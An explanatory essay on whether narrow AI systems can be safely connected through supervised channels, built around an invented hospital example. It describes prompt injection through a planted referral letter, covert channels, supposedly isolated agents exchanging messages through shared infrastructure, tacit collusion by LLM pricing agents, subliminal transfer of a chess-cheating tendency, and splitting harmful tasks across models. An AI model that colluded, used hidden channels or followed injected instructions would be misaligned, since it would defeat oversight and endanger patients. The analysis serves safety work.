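# Whether isolated narrow AI systems can be safely connected

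## The question, the terms and a hospital example

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising images, playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose AI handles many tasks, including some it was not trained to do. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example. People who worry about the risks of AI often regard narrow systems as safer. A narrow system lacks the range of abilities that a serious accident or misuse would seem to need, and it cannot draw on other systems' abilities unless it is connected to them.

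Systems that exchange nothing cannot collaborate. If one program reads a scan and another works out a dose that depends on the scan, something has to carry the result between them. A doctor might read it off one screen and type it into another, a script might copy a file, or the two programs might be linked. So asking whether non-communicating systems could safely collaborate makes little sense if taken literally. People carry the results now, and the useful question is what happens to safety if supervised channels do it instead.

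### Three arrangements

In the isolated arrangement, several narrow systems have no intended way to exchange information, and people carry any results between them. In the gated arrangement, the systems exchange information only through channels that their operators define and supervise. In an open arrangement, any system may send any other system any message, with no enforced check. The comparison that matters is between the isolated and gated arrangements. Open arrangements are included mainly because they provide evidence of what goes wrong without checks.

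An isolated AI system can still affect the world. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, calls a system isolated if it can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels and cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. Its example is an "air-gapped" system, one with no network connection, that deals only with a few trusted developers. Those developers are themselves a channel. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the second condition, since a single channel may be enough to do harm.

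Here, a channel is any path by which one system can affect what another receives, such as a message queue or a nurse carrying information between systems on a clipboard. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication, such as a pattern in the timing of replies. In the gated arrangement, every permitted message passes through a gateway, a program that checks, records or blocks it. A message may be free text or typed. A typed message has fixed fields, each with a fixed set of allowed values.

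*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a "zero-trust" model for AI agents, in which software must authenticate, authorise and encrypt every request between agents. This makes it harder for a compromised agent to reach valuable targets, but it doesn't guarantee protection against covert channels such as steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. A gateway can also verify who sent a message without establishing how it will affect the model that reads it. The paper leaves open how to fit zero-trust controls into systems whose agents write to each other freely.

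The contained architecture is the hardware and software around the systems and their channels that limits what the systems can reach, both inside and outside it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on practitioners' views, lists three forms of architectural containment: separating AI from the conventional core of a system, isolating AI components from one another, and building independent "guardian" systems. One participant wanted developers to keep the AI that writes code separate from the AI that writes its tests, because otherwise the tests check what the code does rather than what it should do. Under this definition, moving from the isolated to the gated arrangement means deliberately giving up a little containment.

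### Two senses of "narrow"

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for a particular task or small set of tasks, and that needs retraining for new ones. A top chess program finds moves that no human could predict, but it still does nothing except play chess. The safety case for narrow systems depends on this predictable scope, even when their results are surprising.

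Many of today's "specialised" agents are general models that someone has given a narrow job and few tools. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes restricting a system's intelligence from restricting its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. Developers can restrict intelligence by training the system on a limited dataset or by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate a generalist). They can then also restrict its affordances to the same domain. In practice, developers often seem to restrict only the affordances.

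The evidence for this is limited but consistent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 20 case studies of deployed agents, 14 of which used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Five used supervised fine-tuning, which is extra training on worked examples, and four of those five still combined the tuned model with off-the-shelf ones. According to *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025), agents that work under one coordinating program often share an underlying model and differ only in their prompts or light fine-tuning. In an extreme case, *Symphony-Coord* (2026) uses one DeepSeek model with five different system prompts, which the routing program treats as five candidate agents.

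Telling a model in a prompt that it is a specialist probably doesn't remove its other abilities, since the label seems to have little effect on performance. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) distinguishes roles that name an identity from roles that tie the model to a capability, such as a particular tool. In its tests, professional labels gave nearly identical performance to no role at all. However, the result covers only one model, GPT-4o-mini, and the tests measured whether roles improved performance, not whether they restricted what the model could do.

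Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent system in any given domain is now usually a general one, and that most domain-specific models are fine-tuned general models. They found two possible obstacles to building truly narrow systems instead, both in a toy task where a small neural network must tell whether certain bits in a string add up to an odd or an even number. One is that a network may need broader training to learn a narrow skill. The hard version of the task involved 16 bits and combined four easy versions of 4 bits each. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard version alone learned it within two billion samples, but 27 of 40 did when the researchers mixed in the easy versions.

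The other obstacle is that unwanted skills are hard to remove. The researchers took networks with two skills and cut away the neurons that mattered least to the one they wanted to keep. Often a little retraining brought back part of the unwanted skill, and how much came back varied with the random starting point of training. Adding a penalty during training that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero largely fixed the problem in the case they show. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad library of text. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about claims that a system is narrow, but they do not prove that narrow training fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar position on "unlearning", which means fine-tuning a large model so that it lacks a specific harmful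 ability. It says that unlearning can make models substantially safer, but that developers have struggled to make the removal withstand later tampering.

This distinction matters when connecting systems. An image classifier that never learned to write code will not start writing it because of a message it receives. A general model given a narrow job still has its other abilities, which are restricted by a prompt and a set of permissions, and a message can undermine the prompt. In the standard attack, prompt injection, someone places text in the system's input that the system wrongly treats as an instruction. Permissions that ordinary software enforces are harder to undermine, but they restrict only the actions they cover.

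### What "remain safe" means

Four things could go wrong when channels replace people. Secrets may leak to systems or people that should not have them. Errors and attacks may spread, as one system's mistake becomes the next system's input. The group may gain a dangerous collective capability, one that no member has alone. And the systems may collude, coordinating against the interests of the people who run them.

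Connecting safe parts does not guarantee a safe whole. Engineers say that a property composes if the whole has it whenever every part does. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that security often does not compose, because each module may be robust while the weakness lies in how the modules interact, for instance in unsafe flows of information between plugins. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some harmful tasks break down into benign subtasks, which makes it hard to decide which individual steps are acceptable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' limits keep the risk of losing control small enough, but adds that such agents could collude.

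The baseline for all four is the isolated arrangement as it actually runs, including its failures. People who carry results mistype, lose and delay them, and pass on things they should not. This work also takes time they could spend on other tasks. A gated arrangement that introduces a new risk might still be better overall if it removes enough of the old ones, and a hospital that finds its isolated systems unsafe gains nothing by keeping them unchanged.

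### Where the proposals came from

The older half of the idea is AI boxing, which means running an AI on a closed computer with very few ways in or out. Its proponents had in mind a single, highly intelligent system, and they repeatedly identified the person operating it as the weak point. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's informal "AI box" experiment, one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, cite the experiment as a sign that human factors make containment difficult. They use the terms boxing, containment and confinement interchangeably, and regard boxing as a way to test AI systems while other safety methods mature, not as a lasting solution.

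Their guidelines sort containment by how much it burdens the people who use it. Light containment means familiar tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds measures such as preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for a system so capable that it could carry out any theoretically possible escape. For this, Babcock and colleagues called for provably secure communication, such as restricting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers and shuffling them securely before anyone reads them. They also wanted to know how much information could pass at maximum security.

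This proposal was meant to stop an AI from manipulating people through the messages it sends them. Extending it to messages between AI systems is not trivial, because a language model can mistake a stray sentence for an instruction, which is a different weakness from a person's susceptibility to persuasion. The idea that carries over is that a message too short and too rigid in format to contain an attack is safer than a long one that someone has inspected.

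The other half of the idea concerns specialists. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2015) proposed stripping a powerful learning system of its knowledge and then teaching separate copies one subject each. Such specialists would solve only parts of problems, which would sharply limit their use in isolation, so he thought it natural to combine them. He wanted them to communicate through fixed interfaces that carry mathematical expressions or engineering specifications, a precursor of the typed message. He also warned of "composing safe components to build risky systems". He later developed the approach into a broader picture of AI as a set of services.

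Aguirre's case for "Tool AI" is the most recent version. He argues that the danger of advanced AI lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that society should build systems that don't combine all three. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes composite systems in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. The composite would be highly general and highly capable, but no component would come close to expert-level general intelligence. He adds in a footnote that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in forms that people cannot follow, but that human understanding should take priority. He also argues that a guarantee for an autonomous part should consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

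A forum essay, *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, is more optimistic. It argues that specialised systems interacting with each other and with people could achieve almost anything, and that a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, will never seek power because it needs no model of a world that includes itself. This may well be true of AlphaFold, but the argument establishes only that the individual systems are safe, while the promised benefits come from combining them. Some researchers suspect that general intelligence could first appear as this kind of patchwork of narrower systems. Aguirre's version is more careful because he accepts that the combined system is general. Its safety then depends on the links between the parts and on the people who monitor them.

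### Four systems in a hospital

An invented hospital with four AI systems illustrates the choice. The scan reader turns images into finding codes, and its developers trained it only on medical images. The note summariser is a general language model with a narrow job, which is to turn free-text records into coded facts such as weight, allergies and current medicines. The dose calculator proposes a dose from a finding and a set of facts. Like the scan reader, it is narrow by training. The pharmacy orderer, another general model with a narrow job, places the order. It is the only system that acts, because its output releases a drug while the others produce information.

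Suppose a patient arrives short of breath and a scan shows a clot in her lung. She needs a blood thinner, and the right dose depends on her weight and kidney function. In the isolated arrangement, there are three handovers between the scan and the drug.

| Handover | What staff carry today | What a channel would carry |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader to dose calculator | A radiologist checks the finding against the image; a doctor types it in | A patient number and one finding code from a fixed list |
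| Note summariser to dose calculator | The doctor looks over the record and types in weight, kidney function, allergies and medicines | The same facts as coded fields with set units and ranges |
| Dose calculator to pharmacy orderer | A pharmacist reviews the proposed dose and enters it | A drug code, an amount and a schedule |

As they copy information, the staff can catch errors, but they can also introduce them or pass on more than is needed. The doctor may notice that a weight of 180 must be in pounds, or that a letter in the file belongs to another patient with the same surname. At the end of a night shift, she may type 81 instead of 18. If she pastes a paragraph from the record to save time, she also transfers everything else in it, including a diagnosis that the pharmacy doesn't need to see.

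With channels, the three handovers take seconds and nobody retypes anything. A gateway can reject a weight outside the allowed range and record every message, but it will not detect a letter for the wrong patient unless somebody has written a check for that. With or without channels, an attacker can reach the note summariser by planting an instruction in a referral letter. A typed channel would stop the text of the instruction from going further. But a summariser that followed the instruction could still report healthy kidneys when the record shows failing ones, and the channel would let this through because "healthy" is an allowed value. The dose calculator would then work correctly from false information and propose too high a dose.

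When the systems are isolated, a pharmacist reviews that proposal before the dose is ordered. The hospital could let channels carry everything between the systems and still require her approval before the pharmacy orderer acts. But no colleague would have looked at the inputs behind the dose, so the hospital would also have to decide whether to show her the scan and the original notes.

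## How safe the systems are when they cannot communicate

The hospital can't judge the risk of adding channels between its systems without knowing how much isolation protects it now. People usually expect isolation to have four benefits. First, systems that exchange nothing can't pool their abilities, so the group can do no more than its members can do separately. Second, a fault in one system doesn't spread to the others. If the scan reader begins to miss clots, the note summariser still works. Third, the systems can't make joint plans. Fourth, when something goes wrong, investigators can trace it to one system, because no other system contributed to its output.

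All of this assumes that the systems really cannot communicate. Separate systems can still be linked through the machines they run on, the environment they act in, shared training, and the people who carry results between them. For the hospital, the importance of these links ranges from very high to almost none.

### Shared machines

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading anything else, but it is harder to stop it from passing what it has read to the program's owner. The customer may never find out about a leak because, unlike a wrong answer, it leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem and sorted the possible channels into three kinds.

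- **Storage channels** use anything that one program can write and another can later read. The obvious case is a file. A less obvious one is a file lock, which stops two programs from using a file at the same time. Whether a file is locked is a piece of information that one program can set and another can test.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program has to produce, such as the bill for its services. The amount charged could encode private data. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
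- **Covert channels**, in his narrower use of the term, are effects that nobody intended to carry information at all. A program can vary how heavily it uses the disk, for example, while another program watches the machine slow down. The channel may be noisy and very slow, but a suitable code can make it reliable as long as the effect is not zero.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because it would rule out even routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He proposed instead that every program a confined program calls must be confined or trusted. A confined program must also keep nothing in memory between runs, or it could collect data and hand it over the next time its owner used it. He wanted the customer to determine what goes into the legitimate and covert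 channels. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system might slow the program down or generate false disk activity to hide its real behaviour. Where that required too many resources, the customer could accept a limited rate of leakage.

The trusted software has to block every channel, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He compiled his list from examples he could think of. More than fifty years later, anyone who claims that two programs on one machine are fully isolated faces the same problem.

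However, Lampson was worried about a program written to leak information and an owner who knows how to read the signal. Narrow systems working as intended include neither. Nothing in the scan reader's training would lead it to encode messages in its disk use, and the dose calculator couldn't decode them. An intruder who took over both systems could make one encode messages and the other decode them, but that would be an ordinary computer security problem.

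Systems that share a machine can disrupt each other without any coded message or intent. Suppose the scan reader and the note summariser run on the same server. A large batch of scans might slow the summariser until its search of the record times out, and the summary that the dose calculator receives would then lack the patient's kidney results.

The patient record is a more important link. When the pharmacy orderer orders a drug, the order goes into the record. The next day the note summariser reads the record and reports the drug as a current medicine, and a doctor types that into the dose calculator. A mistaken order can therefore reach the dose calculator as an established fact. Nobody designed the record to let the systems communicate, but the hospital can't remove this link, because a record that omitted the patient's medicines would be dangerous.

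General-purpose agents may also find links that their operators overlooked. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through shared infrastructure, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Even a leading AI company can evidently be badly wrong about whether its systems are isolated. But these were general agents with cybersecurity skills, and there were far more of them than a hospital would run. One incident also isn't enough to estimate how often isolation fails.

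It is weak evidence about an image classifier, which can't explore a network or decide to leave a file somewhere. It is more relevant to the two general models, the note summariser and the pharmacy orderer. If either can run code or write files, the hospital should not assume that it cannot reach the other.

### Coordination through a shared environment

Systems can also influence each other through the world they act in. The best evidence comes from simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two learning algorithms set prices for two competing firms. The algorithms exchanged no messages, were not instructed to cooperate and started with no knowledge of the market. In each period, each algorithm chose a price based on both firms' prices from the previous period, then received its own profit as feedback.

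The algorithms used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from every available price in every situation. Each firm had 15 possible prices, so there were 225 combinations of previous prices and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period, the algorithm moved the entry it had just used towards the profit it had earned plus the highest profit it estimated for later periods. It chose prices at random at first and relied more on the table over time.

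Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session normally ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. The researchers then measured the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm at the end, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if the firms priced like a single monopolist. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

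Calvano and colleagues tested whether profits were high only because the algorithms had learned badly and missed chances to undercut each other. They forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the algorithm that made it. The extra profit also mostly disappeared when the algorithms had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profit. Both results suggest that the high prices depended on each algorithm's response to the other.

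The algorithms learned slowly, needing about 850,000 periods on average to settle when their learning settings were in the middle of the grid. Language models need far fewer because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the two-firm experiment with agents based on GPT-4. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and received the prices and its own results for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself. The instructions did not mention that the competitor was also a computer program.

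The researchers tried two versions of the instruction, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. In one they repeated the importance of profit, and in the other they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such a plan affects prices, the researchers reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices substantially. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms use different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a related pattern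 in a market with several goods, where language-model agents divided the market between them.

These experiments show that systems can settle into joint behaviour without messages if they interact repeatedly, can see each other's actions, and have rewards that depend on what both do. The algorithms were not fully isolated, because each could see the other's prices, and those prices served as a channel. But an inspector who looked only for messages would have found none. The algorithms earned the profits the firms had asked for, at the customers' expense, so the experiments are not examples of AI systems working against the people who run them.

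The hospital's systems meet few of those conditions. They don't learn while they work, and they don't share a reward. This could change if a supplier regularly retrained the note summariser and the pharmacy orderer to reduce pharmacists' corrections. Both systems would then learn to produce whatever pharmacists leave uncorrected, which could include errors that pharmacists miss.

### A common origin

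Fish and colleagues made sure that the models' suppliers did not train on their agents' queries, because training could have indirectly linked the agents. They left open how serious such a link might be. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, gives some reason to worry about it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but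 for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect seemed to require a shared base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in the original experiments a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggests that the number lists contain traces that affect only models closely related to the one that generated them, so a person or filter checking the lists' content would find nothing wrong.

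Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues raised the share of answers naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% in one Qwen experiment, but the share was only 12.9% when they tested the same student model without the standing instruction that had accompanied its training data. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behaviour.

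Dubiński and colleagues accept that the amount of transfer depends on the set-up, but they found that models can pass on more than simple preferences. They trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then trained a student from the same base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When they changed which parts of the models they trained, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8%. In another experiment, a student picked up a tendency to cheat at a computer chess game from a teacher's number lists. It tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text, which contain more information than the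 text alone.

Two further findings make the effect harder to rule out. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites newer work in which behaviours passed between different model families and survived attempts to filter or paraphrase the data. Using a different base model therefore lowers the risk but may not remove it. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that when teacher and student share a base model, the student often picks up a neighbouring trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A teacher told to prefer emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Some other trait increased more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases, so a test for only the feared trait could miss the transfer.

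All of this happens during training, so two finished systems running side by side do not pass traits to each other in this way. A scan reader trained on images also has little in common with a dose calculator. The hospital's two general models are more alike, and a supplier might fine-tune the pharmacy orderer on thousands of the note summariser's summaries because they are a cheap source of examples. Keeping the finished systems apart in the hospital would not prevent that.

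Two models with the same base are also likely to share some weaknesses, and this simpler problem probably matters more. They may misread the same ambiguous letter in the same way without any transfer between them, and a pharmacist who sees them agree might take this as confirmation. Isolation doesn't prevent these shared errors, although it does keep one system's error from reaching another.

### The people who carry results

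When the systems are isolated, information passes between them mainly through staff, and what staff can pass on depends largely on the form they fill in. A box for the patient's weight accepts only a number, but a comment box accepts any text, including a planted instruction. If a doctor copies a paragraph from a referral letter into the pharmacy orderer's comment box, she may deliver a prompt injection to the one system that can release a drug, without believing the instruction or even noticing it.

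Like the bill in Lampson's example, the handover has to exist, and its format limits how much information can pass through it. The hospital could therefore get part of the benefit of typed messages without connecting anything, by replacing comment boxes with fixed fields for staff to fill in.

Staff can catch errors as they copy, but the systems can also influence the person who is supposed to check them. After reading that the scan reader has found a clot, a doctor may look through the notes for facts that fit and pay less attention to the rest.

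Staff who find the copying tedious may also automate it. A technician might write a script that copies the summariser's text into the pharmacy system every night. Everyone involved would still call the systems isolated, but they would now form an open arrangement, with unchecked text passing between them.

### What isolation costs

For the patient with the clot, staff enter eight items by hand: the finding, four kinds of facts about her, and the drug, amount and schedule. Suppose they get one entry in 200 wrong, a rate invented for illustration. The chance of at least one error in eight entries is then 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 4%. Some of these mistakes would be harmless or caught by the pharmacist, but the calculation shows why a hospital should measure its own error rate before it treats copying by hand as the safe option. Both errors and delays add up over several handovers. If staff take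 twenty minutes to get to each of the three handovers, the patient waits an hour for a drug she needs quickly.

Isolation also prevents the systems from checking their data against each other. Suppose a doctor types a child's weight into the dose calculator as 81 kilograms instead of 18. The note summariser may have extracted the correct figure, but the dose calculator has no access to it. The record may also show that a patient takes a blood thinner, while the pharmacy orderer has only the information somebody entered. In either case, only a person who looks at both screens can notice the conflict.

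Failures are also harder to trace than they should be. If investigators find the figure 81 in the dose calculator's log, they still need to find out whether the summariser reported it or the doctor misread or mistyped it. Each system may keep a good log of its own work, but the step between them often leaves no record. A gateway that stored every message would make this investigation easier.

Isolation has an advantage when the hospital uses one system to check another's work, because a second opinion is more useful if the system giving it hasn't seen the first. Connecting the two could make the check less independent, especially if the second system tended to accept what the first had reported. This is a reason to be selective about which systems to connect, but it doesn't apply to the three handovers in the clot case, where each system needs the previous result to do its job.

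Isolating these four systems seems to protect best against their planning together or pooling their abilities. The scan reader and the dose calculator were never likely to pose those dangers, though the two general models might. Isolation is much less effective against everyday errors, which can pass through the patient record and the staff.

### Checking whether the systems are isolated

The hospital can't prove that no channel exists, for the reason Lampson gave, but it can look for links where they are known to occur. It can also change what one system does, keep everything else the same, and see whether the others are affected. For example, it could send the scan reader an unusually large batch of images while the note summariser works through a fixed set of test records. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the hospital would have to compare many runs with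 and without the extra load.

The table applies these checks to the hospital, with invented findings.

| What to check | How to check it | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and databases | List everything that one system can write and another can read, including suppliers' services | Orders enter the patient record, which the note summariser reads |
| Tools and permissions | Try to reach each system's files from every other system's account | The note summariser can write to a folder that the pharmacy orderer reads |
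| Memory between patients | Run the same test patient before and after a batch of others | The pharmacy orderer consults its log of earlier orders |
| Shared computing power | Overload one system and compare the others' outputs | Summaries omit some laboratory results when the scan reader is busy |
| Retraining | Ask suppliers which systems they retrain, on what data and towards what goal | The supplier plans to retrain the pharmacy orderer on pharmacists' corrections |
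| Common origin | Ask suppliers to name the base models and the sources of training data | Both general models have the same base |
| Handovers by staff | Watch a week of handovers and look for pasted text, shared spreadsheets and scripts | Doctors regularly paste notes into the comment box |

The hospital can fix most of these problems without connecting the systems. It can close the shared folder, stop the orderer from consulting old orders, reserve computing power for the summariser and replace the comment box with fixed fields. It can require the supplier to keep one model's output out of the other's training data. It can't remove the loop through the patient record, but it can label orders that an AI system placed, so that staff know to check them before relying on them. It should repeat the checks whenever a supplier updates a model or staff change how they work.

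It is fairer to compare the gated arrangement with the isolated systems after these repairs than with the hospital's present neglected arrangement. Otherwise, the hospital would credit the new, carefully designed channels with improvements it could have made without them.

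## What the systems could do once combined

Neither the scan reader nor the dose calculator alone can work out a dose of blood thinner from an image of a patient's lungs. The scan reader has no information about drugs, and the dose calculator can't process images. Once a channel carries the scan reader's finding to the dose calculator, the two together can work out the dose, which makes this a collective capability.

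The hospital's staff already get the same result by carrying the finding between the systems themselves, so the treatment isn't new. A channel would let the systems produce that result in seconds, for any number of patients, without anyone making a decision. The hospital would connect the systems to gain some joint abilities of this kind, but it would never have asked for others. It needs to know about both before it builds anything.

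### How a group gains abilities

Groups of systems gain abilities mainly by dividing up work. A person or a coordinating program splits a task into parts and sends each part to the system that does it best. One system's output then becomes another's input, so a system can work on material it couldn't have produced itself.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) illustrates this with a financial report that four agents write together. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B, which has a search tool, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In the example, none of the four agents could have produced the analysis alone.

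The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence that a group of systems is necessary. It is not an experiment, and many general agents can now search, read filings and run code without help.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the mechanism to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a patchwork of agents that each fall short of it. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and they call their claim the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their argument is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will keep buying cheaper specialists, and someone will then build software to coordinate them. Groups of agents also have advantages over human organisations, because agents can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with every member directly.

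The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces a much better coordinating program. A coordinator may not be necessary, since agents could find and use each other's skills. The system could also include people, and if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

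The hypothesis depends on single models continuing to have gaps in their abilities. The paper's evidence is that most models can't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. That figure is out of date, as METR had measured at least one model at 16 hours or more by May 2026. The better single models become, the less reason there is to expect a group to reach general ability first. Groups could still have a cost advantage, though, and stronger members would presumably make a group stronger too.

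### Protocols, and signs of general ability

Specialised agents remain separate systems, however skilled they are, unless they can communicate. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat communication protocols as a main driver of patchwork AGI, perhaps as important as the agents' own skills. Their two examples are the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if standards make it almost free, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safety measures for it.

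The hospital's typed channels would work against this, because somebody has to define each new connection and its fields. That is slow and a little annoying, but it means a new system can't be added to the group without anyone noticing.

A single model's developer can test it for general ability. A patchwork may have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest several things to watch:

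- whether the group routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects
- how hard the most difficult tasks are that the best groups can complete, and how quickly new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable subgroups with heavy traffic form within the network and persist as "intelligence cores"

According to the paper, the process may be continuous, in which case the trend would matter more than any threshold. The measures are sensible, but the paper sets no numbers for them. To apply the first, an operator would have to test each system alone as well as the group. The last is easier to measure if all messages pass through a gateway, but heavy traffic between two systems may only mean that the hospital has had a busy week.

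### Combining safe models for harm

A person can also combine systems that have no connection to each other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with two kinds of language model. The stronger models refused harmful requests, while the weaker ones often complied but did poor work. A simulated attacker split a harmful task in two, giving the stronger model a difficult part that looked harmless and the weaker model an easy part that was harmful. The attacker carried the outputs between the models, which never exchanged messages themselves.

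The main experiment used 300 tasks, each of which called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded at 43% of them, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Splitting the task was not enough by itself, since each model also did badly when it had to do both parts. The gain depended on the pair. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, whereas Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with the same partner.

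For tasks that were harder to split by hand, the weaker model proposed related harmless problems, the stronger model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. On a set of hacking tasks, this raised the best success rate from about 11% to 22%.

A language model wrote the tasks, GPT-4 judged most of the results, and all of the models are now old. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the gap between 3% and 43% is too large to dismiss as judging error. Jones and colleagues also expected the problem to arise where models differ in their tools, information or specialisms, not only in what they refuse, which is closer to the hospital's situation. A member of staff with access to both the note summariser and the pharmacy orderer can already combine them, and isolating the two systems doesn't prevent this.

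Three papers from 2026 treat the same problem mathematically. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule specifies the capabilities needed and what they produce. To find what a group can do, one starts with its members' capabilities, adds everything the rules allow, and repeats until nothing new appears. The result is the group's closure, written cl.

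Suppose that one agent has capability u and another has v, and that the only rule says u and v together produce a forbidden capability f. Then:

cl({u}) = {u}

cl({v}) = {v}

cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

Each agent is safe alone, but the pair is unsafe. This couldn't happen if every rule needed only one capability, because the group's closure would then be the union of its members' closures. A group can do more than its members can separately only if some rule needs capabilities from more than one of them. In the hospital, u might be reading a referral letter, v ordering a drug, and f ordering a drug because a letter said so.

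Spera, whose company has filed a provisional patent on the method, admits that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. As evidence that capabilities often combine, the paper reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks using several tools had at least one step that depended on several capabilities at once. This figure doesn't measure how often those combinations are dangerous. A more important limitation is that the calculation covers only the rules somebody has written down, so it would miss abilities that nobody anticipated.

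*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies the method to customer service at a telephone company. A billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone, but together they reach a forbidden capability. The paper claims that every pair of agents in the example is safe, which can't be right, because these two are an unsafe pair. Testing them together would have found the problem. Testing every pair can miss a problem only when a rule requires capabilities from at least three different agents.

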